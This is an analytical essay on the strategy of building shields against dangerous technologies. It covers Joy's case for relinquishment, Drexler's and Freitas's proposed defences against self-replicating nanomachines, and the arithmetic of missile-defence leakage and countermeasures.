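# Building a shield against each dangerous technology: the strategy and the case against it

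## The proposal to shield against each dangerous technology, and Joy's argument against it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity survived. An engineered virus that killed nearly everyone would be one. Self-replicating machines and advanced artificial intelligence might do harm on the same scale. A society that foresees such a technology can try to stop people from developing it, or it can allow them to develop it and build a defence against it.

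In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a defence against self-replicating machines. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the strategy of building such defences in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He argued that the defences would fail or cause harm themselves, and that people would have to give up the most dangerous technologies.

### Shields and prevention

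A shield is a defence built to stop or reduce the harm from one particular technology once that technology exists. A vaccine against an engineered virus is a shield because it protects people from the virus but doesn't keep anyone from making it. Prevention is any measure that keeps people from developing, obtaining or using a dangerous technology, such as a ban on exporting the equipment needed to grow the virus. Doctors would call the vaccine prevention too, since it prevents disease, but in the argument about dangerous technologies, a measure counts as prevention only if it acts on the technology rather than on the harm.

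Monitoring can be part of a shield or a form of prevention, depending on when it detects the danger. If a city samples its water and finds an engineered bacterium, the attack has already happened, so the sampling is part of a shield. Police surveillance of a group is prevention if it leads to arrests before the members finish growing the bacterium.

Relinquishment, the most thorough kind of prevention, means deciding not to develop a technology or not to pursue the knowledge behind it. Joy's model for this in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. One person can also relinquish a technology. A month after the essay came out, *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson, 2000) quoted Joy as saying, "I won't work on nanotechnology" (engineering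 at the scale of molecules).

Dual-use technologies can serve both protective and harmful ends, which makes it harder to choose between shields and prevention. For example, researchers can study the genome of the 1918 influenza virus to learn why the virus was so deadly, but an attacker could use the same data as a recipe. In an October 2005 *New York Times* article, Joy and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose predictions had first alarmed him, objected to the genome's publication. They suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as the effect of one key mutation, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances.

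### The Lifeboat Foundation's list

The Lifeboat Foundation, a small American non-profit founded in 2002, took the idea of one shield per danger literally. In August 2006 it launched four programmes called BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats. It planned eleven more, including an AsteroidShield and an AntimatterShield, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). It also once planned a ParticleAcceleratorShield, an AlienShield and a SunShield, the last for when the sun becomes a red giant. By January 2026 its list of current programmes included an AIShield and a ScientificFreedomShield to protect scientists from ill-judged administrative controls.

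The Lifeboat Foundation based the list on the view, stated in its *FAQ*, that slowing a dangerous technology is usually not feasible. It would therefore try to speed up defences against every threat, and would support relinquishment where that could work. A good part of what it backed under this policy was not shields in the strict sense.

| Danger | What Lifeboat backed | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
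| Engineered pathogens | Respirators, ultraviolet light in ventilation systems, drug stockpiles, fast gene sequencing, new vaccines; also screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Shield, except for the screening, which is prevention |
| Self-replicating machines | A network of sensors and responders that would act as an "immune system" | Shield |
| Hostile AI | Research on "Friendly AI" | A safer design for the technology itself |
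| Nuclear weapons | Faster removal of weapons from the former Soviet Union | Prevention |
| Asteroids | Telescope surveys and a trial deflection | Shield against a natural danger |

The most concrete plan was Maurer's *BioShield*, which called for governments to stockpile two reusable respirators for every citizen and to test water supplies for stretches of DNA that even an engineered organism would need. Companies that make DNA to order would also check each order for dangerous sequences. Preventive rules like this would slow down anyone building a weapon until the shield was complete. For nuclear weapons, Lifeboat backed only disarmament, not interceptors.

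Very little came of the list. The Lifeboat Foundation wanted a $100 billion programme for BioShield. It set up a fund for NanoShield in January 2008, but its spokesman conceded in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) that the money would not go to orbiting lasers or "massive utility fog curtains" in the near future. The fund was meant to pay for one theoretical study. Freitas asked for $10,000 in the first year and $20,000 in the next in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*.

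Freitas asked whether the threat could exist in the form people feared. A microscopic machine that ate living matter and built copies of itself out of diamond-like parts would have to put almost every atom in the right place. His calculations suggested that the necessary reactions are very reliable at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but that competing reactions might spoil them at room temperature. One misplaced atom could ruin the copy, and a machine that small would have no room for spare production lines or for checking each step. If errors were frequent enough, replication would stall, and the defender's job would become much easier. This was a sensible thing to find out first, but it was still far from building a shield.

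The Lifeboat Foundation's account of its activities in 2025 lists a book of stories and essays, a rebuilt website, a blog with nearly 150,000 posts and many conferences, but no shield. The account accompanied an appeal for $25,000. A charity working on that scale could never have built a shield for the whole planet, so its record is poor evidence about whether a government could.

### Joy's argument

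Lifeboat favored shields because it believed that slowing technology down rarely works, whereas Joy had favored slowing technology down because he believed that shields would not work.

Joy's essay concerns genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought them worse than the weapons of the twentieth century for two reasons. Their products can copy themselves, so a single release may grow without limit, whereas a bomb goes off once. They also need no rare materials or large plants, so small groups and even individuals could use them. Joy first considered colonising space as a response, but doubted that people could leave their problems behind. He then considered erecting "a series of shields to defend against each of the dangerous technologies".

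Joy began his case against the proposal with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's attempt to design a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. He cited the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions about the project and wrote about it in *Science* in 1998. Clarke thought local defences might, "at vast expense", stop all but a few percent of incoming missiles, but wrote that "the much touted idea of a national umbrella was nonsense". He also reported the physicist Luis Alvarez's remark that its advocates were "very bright guys with no common sense".

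In the second passage Joy quotes from him, Clarke suspected that "a total defense might indeed be possible in a century or so". But he wrote that the technology behind it would also produce "weapons so terrible that no one would bother with" ballistic missiles.

Joy then discussed Drexler's proposed shield against replicators, which Joy considered extremely dangerous in itself. He covered robotics and genetic engineering in a couple of sentences, writing that "similar difficulties apply" but giving no example for either. The passage is only a few paragraphs long and contains four premises.

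1. Nobody can build a good enough shield in time. The Strategic Defense Initiative is the evidence, and the words "in time" carry much of the weight, since Clarke did not rule out a total defence for ever. Joy called the new technologies "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest". That time frame was short: he expected the breakthrough to molecular machines that can build almost anything within about twenty years, and thought intelligent robots possible by 2030.

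2. The shield would itself be dangerous. Joy's example is Drexler's design, which was to work as an immune system for the living world. Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and Joy saw no way to rule out the same fault on the scale of the biosphere.

3. Developing the shield would yield technologies as dangerous as the threat. This is the lesson Joy took from Clarke's second remark, and it would hold even if the finished shield never misfired, because the knowledge gained along the way would be enough to arm someone. He put the side effects of development as "at least as dangerous as the technologies we are trying to protect against".

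4. Relinquishment is the only realistic alternative. By this Joy meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The argument also needs a fifth premise, which Joy never lists, that every shield must hold because one failure may be final. Without this premise, Clarke's first remark supports Joy's case much less than he wanted. A defence that stopped all but a few percent of an attack would save many lives, and against most weapons people would call it a triumph. It fails only if the few percent that get through are enough to ruin everything. Joy plainly believed they could be. He quoted Drexler's own warning that we "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", meaning molecular machines that copy themselves, and added that a simple laboratory accident could end humanity. Later in the essay,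 he warned that people who wait until the last moment to do the right thing might lose the chance to act at all.

Joy's opponents also accept this premise. The Lifeboat Foundation said it existed because, after such a disaster, "humanity may have no possibility to correct the error", and it cited Kurzweil's statement that trial and error is no way to handle existential risks. Lifeboat concluded that work on the shields should start early, while Joy concluded that we should not depend on them.

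Joy summed up the options he had rejected as "either undesirable or unachievable or both", so not all of his objections to shields had to be right. It would be enough to show either that nobody could build the shield in time or that a working shield would put everyone in as much danger as the original threat. Showing a smaller danger would not be enough, because a risky shield may still be better than none.

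Joy's argument for relinquishment is easier to challenge. He reached it by elimination, so it works only if he considered every serious option, including mixtures such as the one in the BioShield plan. It also works only if people could carry out relinquishment. He offered the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as grounds for hope, but admitted that checking compliance would be difficult.

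Lifeboat conceded part of the second premise. Its own *FAQ* warns that the owners of a NanoShield might use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or a hacker might turn it destructive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further when he declined an invitation to join the foundation's scientific advisory board. *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005) argues that with events this improbable, nobody can say which protective measures would be effective, and that any of them might raise the risk. He gave the joking example of a siege by alien warships that only self-replicating machines could destroy, after humanity had outlawed those machines as a precaution. His doubt applies to relinquishment as much as to shields.

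Joy himself later supported both limits and defenses. The 2005 article that called for limits on publishing the influenza genome also called for "a new Manhattan Project to develop specific defenses" against viruses. In February 2006 his venture-capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, announced a $200 million fund for work on detection, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs. Joy helped to launch it, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006), which announced that he had won the foundation's annual prize. Several of the fund's companies went on to work against COVID-19, according to Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020).

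That record fits poorly with the claim that genetic engineering is too powerful to shield against, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that vaccines and drugs are worth having as long as nobody relies on them for the survival of the species. Which claim is right depends on the premises, and each premise has to be tested separately. Drexler's design comes first because it is the only shield against the new technologies that Joy examined by name.

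## Active shields against self-replicating machines

Nobody has built a machine that can live in the open, feed on living matter and copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five abilities that such a replicator would have to combine in one tiny body: moving about, protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying its own blueprints and a computer to read them, digesting whatever it found, and building working parts from the result. The Center concluded that manufacturers could not create such a machine by accident but that somebody might one day build one on purpose. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) puts the necessary technology decades in the future. Nobody has built a shield against one either, so supporters and critics of shields both argue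 from calculations and analogies.

### Buying time, then building the shield

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything from common materials, including more assemblers. He warned that a tough, omnivorous replicator could out-compete bacteria and destroy the living world within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem".

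Drexler expected some government or alliance to develop assemblers first, and he wrote his plan for this "leading force". Its engineers could build replicators that stop after a fixed number of copies, or that need an artificial vitamin found only in the laboratory. He thought such precautions would prevent accidents. Thieves and rival governments were a harder problem, because they would look for ways around every precaution.

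He proposed to give them less reason to try. "Limited assemblers" would supply the public with cheap houses, cars and computers, but would make only what their programs allowed. Anyone who needed a freely programmable assembler would use one inside a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. Its work space would be no wider than a human hair, surrounded by sensors, a diamond shell and a charge that would burn everything inside if anyone tried to break in. Information, but not machines, could leave the laboratory. The leading force would also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers.

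Drexler called the secrecy and the safe substitutes "no more than delaying tactics", because other people would want the power that assemblers bring and would sooner or later develop them independently. He thought that hiding behind a wall or moving far away would not solve the problem either. One breach could bring disaster, and a fixed wall might keep out mindless replicators but would not withstand an organised attacker.

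Drexler therefore wanted an active shield, meaning an automated or semi-automated defence that protects without threatening anyone. Microscopic machines would patrol the environment much as white blood cells patrol the body. He described three steps, sensing, assessing and acting, for a space-based defence against missiles. Against replicators, the shield would have to detect an unfamiliar machine, judge whether it was dangerous and, if so, destroy it. An active shield is much harder to build than a wall that blocks everything, because it has to tell a dangerous replicator from a harmless machine or a living cell.

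Drexler acknowledged the plan's weakest point. He wrote that dangerous replicators would be "far simpler to design" than any defence against them, just as bacteria are simpler than the immune systems that fight them. The shield would also need parts that only assemblers could make, so nobody could build it until dangerous replicators were already possible. Engineers could design it beforehand, but he did not think this would be enough to prevent "a time of danger". The sealed laboratories, limited assemblers and secrecy were meant to get the world through that period.

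During this period, the leading force would develop the shield through contests in which engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems built threats and shields and tested them against each other inside the sealed laboratories. Drexler took the idea from EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game. The best shields would then undergo trials in Earthlike environments in space, because tests in a chamber as wide as a hair can't show how a shield would behave in a forest.

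He expected the defence to win partly because cells have used molecular machines to hold off viruses through a billion-year arms race, and because a defender on home ground has stockpiles, local knowledge and allies. He admitted that these natural defences have often failed. The argument is also weaker than it looks because its examples come only from species that survived.

His better argument was that the leading force would have a head start. If its automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, it could do a million years' worth of design in one year. It could also use its military advantage to stop others from catching up, and the shield would then have to stop only what attackers could gather in secret. The plan therefore works only if one power gets far ahead of the others and then behaves well. When Joy reread the book in 1999, he found some of its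 safeguards naive.

### How fast replicators could spread

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, the first systematic estimate of the danger appeared. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how quickly replicators could eat the biosphere, which he called "ecophagy". He started with the simplest case, in which nothing slows them down and their total mass M grows exponentially from an initial mass M₀:

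M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

Here t is the time since release and τ is the time constant, the time the mass takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2×10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. That is about 7×10³² times the mass of a single replicator, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the growth takes about 76 time constants.

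Freitas put the time constant for replication at about 100 seconds, assuming a replicator with two molecular arms that each place about a million atoms per second. At that speed, the replicators would consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce and can feed on only certain substances.

The formula assumes that every part starts work as soon as it is finished. If a copy has to be complete before it can start building, the population only doubles every 100 seconds, and the whole process takes about 109 doublings, or three hours. Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, also arrived at three hours, but his figures are inconsistent. He assumed 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms in the biosphere and 10⁶ in each replicator, which is enough carbon for 10³⁹ replicators, yet he wrote that 10³⁴ copies would replace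 the biomass. That many copies would need 10⁴⁰ atoms, which is much closer to Freitas's estimate of about 5×10⁴⁰, so the mistake is probably in the 10⁴⁵. Making 10³⁹ copies would take only about half an hour longer than making 10³⁴.

Replicators also have to reach their food. A wind of ten metres a second would take about a month to spread them over the Earth from a single release. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. The two-hour catastrophe is therefore possible only as a planned attack. Kurzweil described a stealthier version in which the replicators spread thinly for weeks, eating almost nothing, and then multiply everywhere at once in about 90 minutes.

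### Why waste heat matters

Neither the two hours nor the 90 minutes takes account of heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, and a large population working at full speed would warm the whole planet. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more, so any limit on the temperature also limits how fast the replicators can grow. In his model, the shortest possible time for the last doubling is

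t = E / (P_out − P_sun)

where E is the heat released during that doubling, P_out is the power the Earth radiates at the chosen temperature and P_sun is the power it absorbs from sunlight. He calculated the time for several temperatures and several energy costs, starting from a surface at about 8°C because the model leaves out greenhouse gases.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
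|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | about 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

This leads to his best-known result, that replicators which add only about 4°C to the Earth's temperature need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators give off more heat and are easier to detect. The heat would also show up early. With a limit of 27°C, it would begin to slow the replicators when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things. From then on, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so the slow phase would last about twice as long as its final doubling.

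The energy needed for replication matters most. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, heat hardly slows the replicators at all. Freitas replied that nobody had a design nearly that efficient, and that living things, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. That is a good reason to expect the first replicators to give off a lot of heat, but it is little evidence about later ones.

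The 20 months are also too long by Freitas's own figures. They imply that the last doubling would release about 5×10²³ joules, as if the replicators would convert all 5×10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter into copies of themselves. But he had calculated that the carbon would run out at 1.2×10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators, and the last doubling would build only half of that. This would release about 6×10²² joules, which would take about ten weeks at 4°C of warming. He also estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release only 10²³ joules, so living matter couldn't supply 5×10²³. With the last doubling corrected, the slow phase lasts around five months. Defenders would have less warning than Freitas claimed, but still far more than two hours.

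He also assumed that the heat would stay near the surface. If it mixed perfectly into the oceans and the ground, the temperature would rise by only about a hundredth of a degree. He thought such mixing unlikely because the replicators would sit on leaves and wood, under a thin, insulating layer of still air.

The heat limit protects the biosphere only from replicators that have to consume it. A designer who wanted only to kill could have them multiply quietly to a modest number and then attack. Freitas estimated that about 40 grams of them, spread through a human body, could kill a person in one second. He also described an airborne "gray dust" that would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide instead of living things. After about 1.85 days, the dust would dim the sky by 1%, enough for existing instruments to detect, and three and a half hours later it would block the sun completely. Better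 dust monitors might detect it sooner, but a shield against gray dust would still need its defenders built and in place before the attack.

### A shield that attacks what it protects

Freitas concluded that effective defences were feasible. Joy was appalled, and later in 2000 he called the proposed shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it", as Freitas and Merkle report. Joy had originally objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere, as the immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease.

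Kurzweil replied that nobody would choose to live without an immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, since a person without one would die within weeks. He is right that the chance that a shield would misfire is not enough to rule it out. But a person without an immune system dies because germs attack constantly. Replicators do not attack at present, and nobody knows how often they would in the future.

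Suppose that p is the chance that replicators destroy the biosphere if there is no shield, and that a shield would prevent a share s of those disasters. The shield is worth having only if the chance that it causes such a disaster itself is smaller than p × s. If p is 1% and s is 90%, the shield's own risk has to be below 0.9%. A person without an immune system would almost certainly die of infection, so even a fairly dangerous immune system is worth having. Kurzweil's analogy to the immune system doesn't settle whether to build a shield, because nobody knows the risk from replicators or the risk from the shield.

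The human immune system also has a very long track record. People with faulty versions died, while others survived and passed on better ones. A planetary shield could not improve this way because there is only one biosphere. A designed system does have some advantages over an evolved one, since engineers can give it an off switch and a limit on copying, and can test it against the worst threats they can invent. Drexler wanted several teams to design the parts independently, because spare parts don't help if they all share the same flaw. His contests and space habitats would give the shield its own track record, but only against the threats and in the surroundings that the testers had thought of.

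Freitas's defence against gray dust shows how many details a shield would have to address. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of nanorobots from each of a million sites. The robots would spread a net around the Earth, with holes less than half a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. In the footnotes he adds that insects and an estimated 300 billion birds could not pass through the net, and that some would be carrying the dust in their bodies, so the shield would need procedures to quarantine and inspect them.

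False alarms are a danger even without a design fault. To protect all plants, animals and fungi, Freitas imagined 10²¹ nanorobots that would examine every cell about once a year, or 3×10²⁶ cells in all. If they made one mistake in every 10²⁰ inspections, they would still attack about three million healthy cells a year. That loss would be negligible in itself, but if every alarm made the defenders multiply, each mistake could start a catastrophe.

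Kurzweil expected the shield to develop gradually as people responded to each new threat, the way protection against computer viruses did. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning against relying on trial and error.

### Should the defenders copy themselves?

Joy's second premise is much stronger against a shield whose defenders replicate. If the defenders don't replicate, a fault can do no more damage than the existing machines are capable of, and those machines will eventually wear out. The nets and their carriers would weigh about 88,000 tonnes in total, which is a large amount of machinery to malfunction, but the amount would not grow.

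Freitas thought that non-replicating defenders would be enough. Factories around the world would make them in advance and produce more when an alarm came. They would have the advantage because it takes less effort to wreck a complicated machine than to build one. He gave a condition for holding an outbreak steady:

G ≥ (d/τ) × B

G is the mass of the defenders and B is the mass of the replicators. d is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator, and τ is now the time a replicator needs to copy itself. If d is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, one kilogram of defenders can hold back ten kilograms of replicators.

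A fixed stock of defenders can fail if surveillance detects the replicators late. Replicators that double every 100 seconds increase a thousandfold in about 17 minutes. If the alarm comes 17 minutes late, the defenders need a thousand times as much mass, and factories that do not replicate may not be able to supply it.

Kurzweil (2006) describes a debate with Freitas over whether defenders must self-replicate. Kurzweil accepted that non-replicating defenders would work in the early stages, but argued that as replicators became more intelligent and varied, a static defence would fail and defenders would have to multiply on the spot. He added that biological defences had evolved to do the same. But evolution could not build factories and stockpile defenders in advance, so its solution is weak evidence of what engineers would need. Kurzweil offered no calculation for the later stage, whereas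 Freitas had worked through several kinds of attack. Freitas has the better case until someone describes an attack that a prepared stock could not handle.

Two further points favour him. First, he suspects that diamond-building reactions may be too unreliable at room temperature for replicators to work, in which case replicating defenders made of the same material would fail too. Freitas noted, however, that factories could refrigerate the delicate steps and that nanorobots that do no such building would still work at room temperature, so non-replicating defenders would remain possible. Second, Chris Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that productive nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators and that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one. Kurzweil supported a similar guideline but wanted an exception for the planetary immune system. Under that exception,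 people would design, test and release the kind of machine that everyone else had agreed not to build.

In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) proposed an extreme version of the replicating shield, in which defenders would fill the air, the oceans and the ground before any attack. Each would constantly broadcast a signal that all was well, and if the signals from an area stopped, the surrounding defenders would multiply and attack. This would defeat an enemy who destroyed the defenders or jammed their signals, but an ordinary transmitter breakdown would also cause the defenders to multiply.

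Marlow rejected any central command because an enemy might capture it and turn the whole swarm against the Earth. But this also leaves the swarm without an off switch, and he conceded that if it went rogue on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it". He called his own plan insane but thought going without it was probably more insane. The "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, is a compromise in which replicators must get their copying instructions from a secure central source. Defenders built this way would stop multiplying if the source stopped transmitting, but an attacker would try to destroy or take over the source first.

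### Watchers that watch one another

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler started in the late 1980s to prepare society for advanced technologies, has considered who should control the shield. Peterson and colleagues proposed a decentralised shield in 2017, and the institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* develops the idea as "multipolar active shields". The institute fears that cheap technology will let a few people kill everyone. It equally fears the obvious remedy, a world authority with enough surveillance and force to stop them, because such an authority could itself destroy civilisation or be taken over by people who would misuse it.

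In the multipolar version, many parties run separate parts of the shield. Each part monitors the others as well as any dangerous activity outside the shield. If one part attacks without cause, the rest combine to overpower it. The parties would publish the design, test it together and switch on their parts at the same time. Nobody would have to trust any single operator, since the system is designed on the assumption that any part can be corrupted.

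This improves on Drexler's plan, which depends on one leading force behaving well, but it does less to answer Joy's objection. Parts that monitor each other can catch one that behaves differently, but if they all use the same published rule for recognising replicators and the rule is wrong, they will all make the same mistake and none will detect it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Drexler's independent designs would make it less likely, but they would also disagree more often, and a shield that waits for a majority before acting loses time while the replicators double.

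An active shield would require extraordinary surveillance. Inspectors can find a nuclear programme because it needs uranium and large buildings, and few people have private reasons to own either. To catch someone making a replicator, the shield would have to monitor work on molecules in small laboratories full of general-purpose equipment. The Foresight Institute writes of "almost unimaginable surveillance levels" and accepts that people's homes may no longer be private.

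It suggests that encryption could make this tolerable. The system would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about what is in the bag. Sensors would encrypt everything they recorded, and the system would disclose only information that met criteria agreed beforehand. The US National Security Agency once had a similar prototype called ThinThread, which kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

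The institute also acknowledges that if part of the shield secretly leaks what it has recorded, the other parts may be unable to detect it, whereas they can detect a wrongful use of force. Inspectors would need to prove that a system designed to hide information was not also passing it to someone.

Deployment might be the most dangerous moment. A country that finished its part early could switch it on alone and dominate the others, and fear of this would give every country a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues say they have no simple answer, as does the later Foresight text. The institute also admits to "the great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It would still try to build one, because it expects governments to automate surveillance and enforcement anyway, with fewer controls.

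The same network could also be used to find people making engineered pathogens, a much nearer danger, and the institute sees this as a reason to build it. For replicators alone, the trade-off looks poor at present, because people would have to accept the surveillance and the risk of a takeover immediately in return for protection from a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

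## How good a shield has to be

Nobody can test a shield against replicators yet, but analysts of missile defence have worked out how a shield's quality depends on its parts, and much of their arithmetic applies to other dangers. Clarke's figure of a few percent was a guess at leakage, the share of attacks that get through a defence. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many attacks come and how much harm each one does.

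### The leakage formula

Suppose that each interceptor stops a warhead with probability p and that the defender fires k interceptors at every warhead. If the misses are independent, so that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely, all k interceptors miss with probability

L = (1−p)^k

L is the leakage. The defender stops all of N warheads with probability

P = [1 − (1−p)^k]^N

If p is 0.5 and k is 4, one warhead in sixteen gets through. Against ten warheads, the defender has about a 52% chance of stopping them all. Against a thousand, about 62 get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is practically zero.

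| Interceptors per warhead (p = 0.5) | Leakage | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Average leaks from 1,000 | Chance of stopping all of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 52% | 62 | practically 0 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 92% | 8 | 0.04% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 14 | 0.006% | 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

Each extra interceptor per warhead halves the share of warheads that get through. Defending against 1,000 warheads instead of 10 therefore takes eleven interceptors per warhead instead of four, though the total rises from 40 to 11,000. In theory, a defender with enough money can get almost any level of protection from mediocre interceptors.

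The United States relies on this effect. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) traced the official claim that the country's defence against long-range missiles was effective in the "high 90s" to the firing of four interceptors at each target. The United States had enough interceptors to do this against at most seven missiles at once. With four interceptors per target, each has to hit only about 58% of the time to give a 97% chance of stopping a missile. Even then, the chance of stopping all seven would be about 81%.

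A defence that destroys a high percentage of warheads can also leave a large chance of disaster. One American requirement was 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) pointed out that, for an attack of twenty warheads, this permits one leak and leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that a warhead gets through. Wilkening judged defences by the chance that nothing leaks, because the warheads might carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

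### Failures that more interceptors cannot fix

The formula depends on independent misses, and a common-mode failure breaks that condition because every interceptor misses for the same reason. Suppose there is a probability c that the attacker has a decoy that no interceptor can tell from a warhead, and that the whole defence fails if so. The chance of full success becomes

P = (1−c) × [1 − (1−p)^k]^N

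The second factor can't exceed 1, so P can't exceed 1−c, however many interceptors the defender buys. If c is 10%, going from four interceptors per warhead to eleven cuts the average number of leaks from a thousand warheads only from about 156 to about 100. Even that average is misleading, because with eleven interceptors per warhead, usually at most one warhead gets through in nine attacks out of ten, and all thousand get through in the tenth.

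Some faults affect each warhead separately, as when a radar loses track of one. If this happens to each warhead with probability c, the chance of stopping all N warheads is at most (1−c)^N, which falls as the attack grows. By Wilkening's calculation, a defender who wants an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack must correctly track and identify each one at least 97.8% of the time, even with perfect interceptors.

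Engineers often discover shared faults late. An American interceptor failed a test in 2013, reportedly because of its battery. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* notes that both deployed types of interceptor apparently had the same problem, which earlier and easier tests had not revealed. Planners of nuclear attacks also overlooked a shared fault. They used the leakage formula to work out how many warheads would destroy a missile silo, but the National Academies call that calculation "naive" because the part most likely to fail was the missile, whose several warheads would all fail with it.

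Layering a defence helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. Wilkening calculated that two independent layers, each 97% effective, would have about a 90% chance of stopping all of a hundred warheads. If a shared fault let just 1% of warheads through both layers, that chance would drop to about a third. The rate of shared faults is the most important number in the calculation and the hardest to measure, since he saw few ways to test for them under realistic wartime conditions.

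### What the attacker can change

A countermeasure is anything an attacker does to defeat a shield. Putting a warhead inside a large balloon can lower p by making an interceptor aim at the wrong spot. Jamming the radars raises c. Decoys use up interceptors. Attackers can also destroy the defence first or deliver the weapon by another route.

Suppose the attacker in the example with 40 interceptors and ten warheads adds 30 perfect decoys. The defender can then fire only one interceptor at each object. On average five warheads get through, and the chance of stopping all ten falls from 52% to 0.1%, even though each interceptor is as reliable as before. With imperfect decoys, the defender has to decide how much an object must resemble a warhead before firing at it. A stricter rule wastes fewer interceptors on decoys but lets more real warheads pass unopposed.

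Wilkening observed that the attacker often has the last move, but he thought American defences might keep up with countermeasures from poorer states such as North Korea, though probably not with those from Russia or China. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), by Stein, Lewis and Lair, reaches a similar view of the space-based interceptors in Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. It describes highly effective countermeasures as "within easy reach" of Russia and China.

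One of these countermeasures is a missile that burns out sooner. Space-based interceptors are meant to hit a missile while its engines still burn. If the defender needs 45 seconds to detect the launch and decide, an interceptor has 205 seconds to reach a missile that burns for 250 seconds, but only 55 seconds to reach one that burns for 100. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the time it has, so the defender would need about fourteen times as many interceptors against the same number of 100-second missiles. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that an adversary could build such a missile by giving up some payload.

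### The Nitze criteria

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, the Reagan administration's most experienced arms-control adviser, set out conditions for deploying the Strategic Defense Initiative. Time magazine reported two of them. The defence had to be survivable, since a vulnerable one would tempt an enemy to strike it first, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding weapons to overcome them. Reagan made both official policy that May in the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). By early 1987 his staff also listed military effectiveness, and the three together are usually called the Nitze criteria.

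A defence that cannot survive an attack has a common-mode failure that the enemy can cause on purpose. In the memorandum *SDI Briefing*, Tobey and Steiner, two members of Reagan's National Security Council staff, complained that a Pentagon paper had dealt with this problem in half a page. The paper compared some 220 defensive satellites with the few dozen Soviet interceptors that might reach them, but left out ballistic missiles, which the Soviets could reprogram to hit targets in orbit and open a gap in the defence.

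A defence meets the cost condition if its cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to cancel each extra dollar the attacker spends, is below 1. Suppose, with invented prices, that a missile carrying one warhead costs $40 million and an interceptor costs $50 million. As before, the defender fires four interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor hits half the time. The defender must then spend $200 million on new interceptors for every new missile, a ratio of 5.

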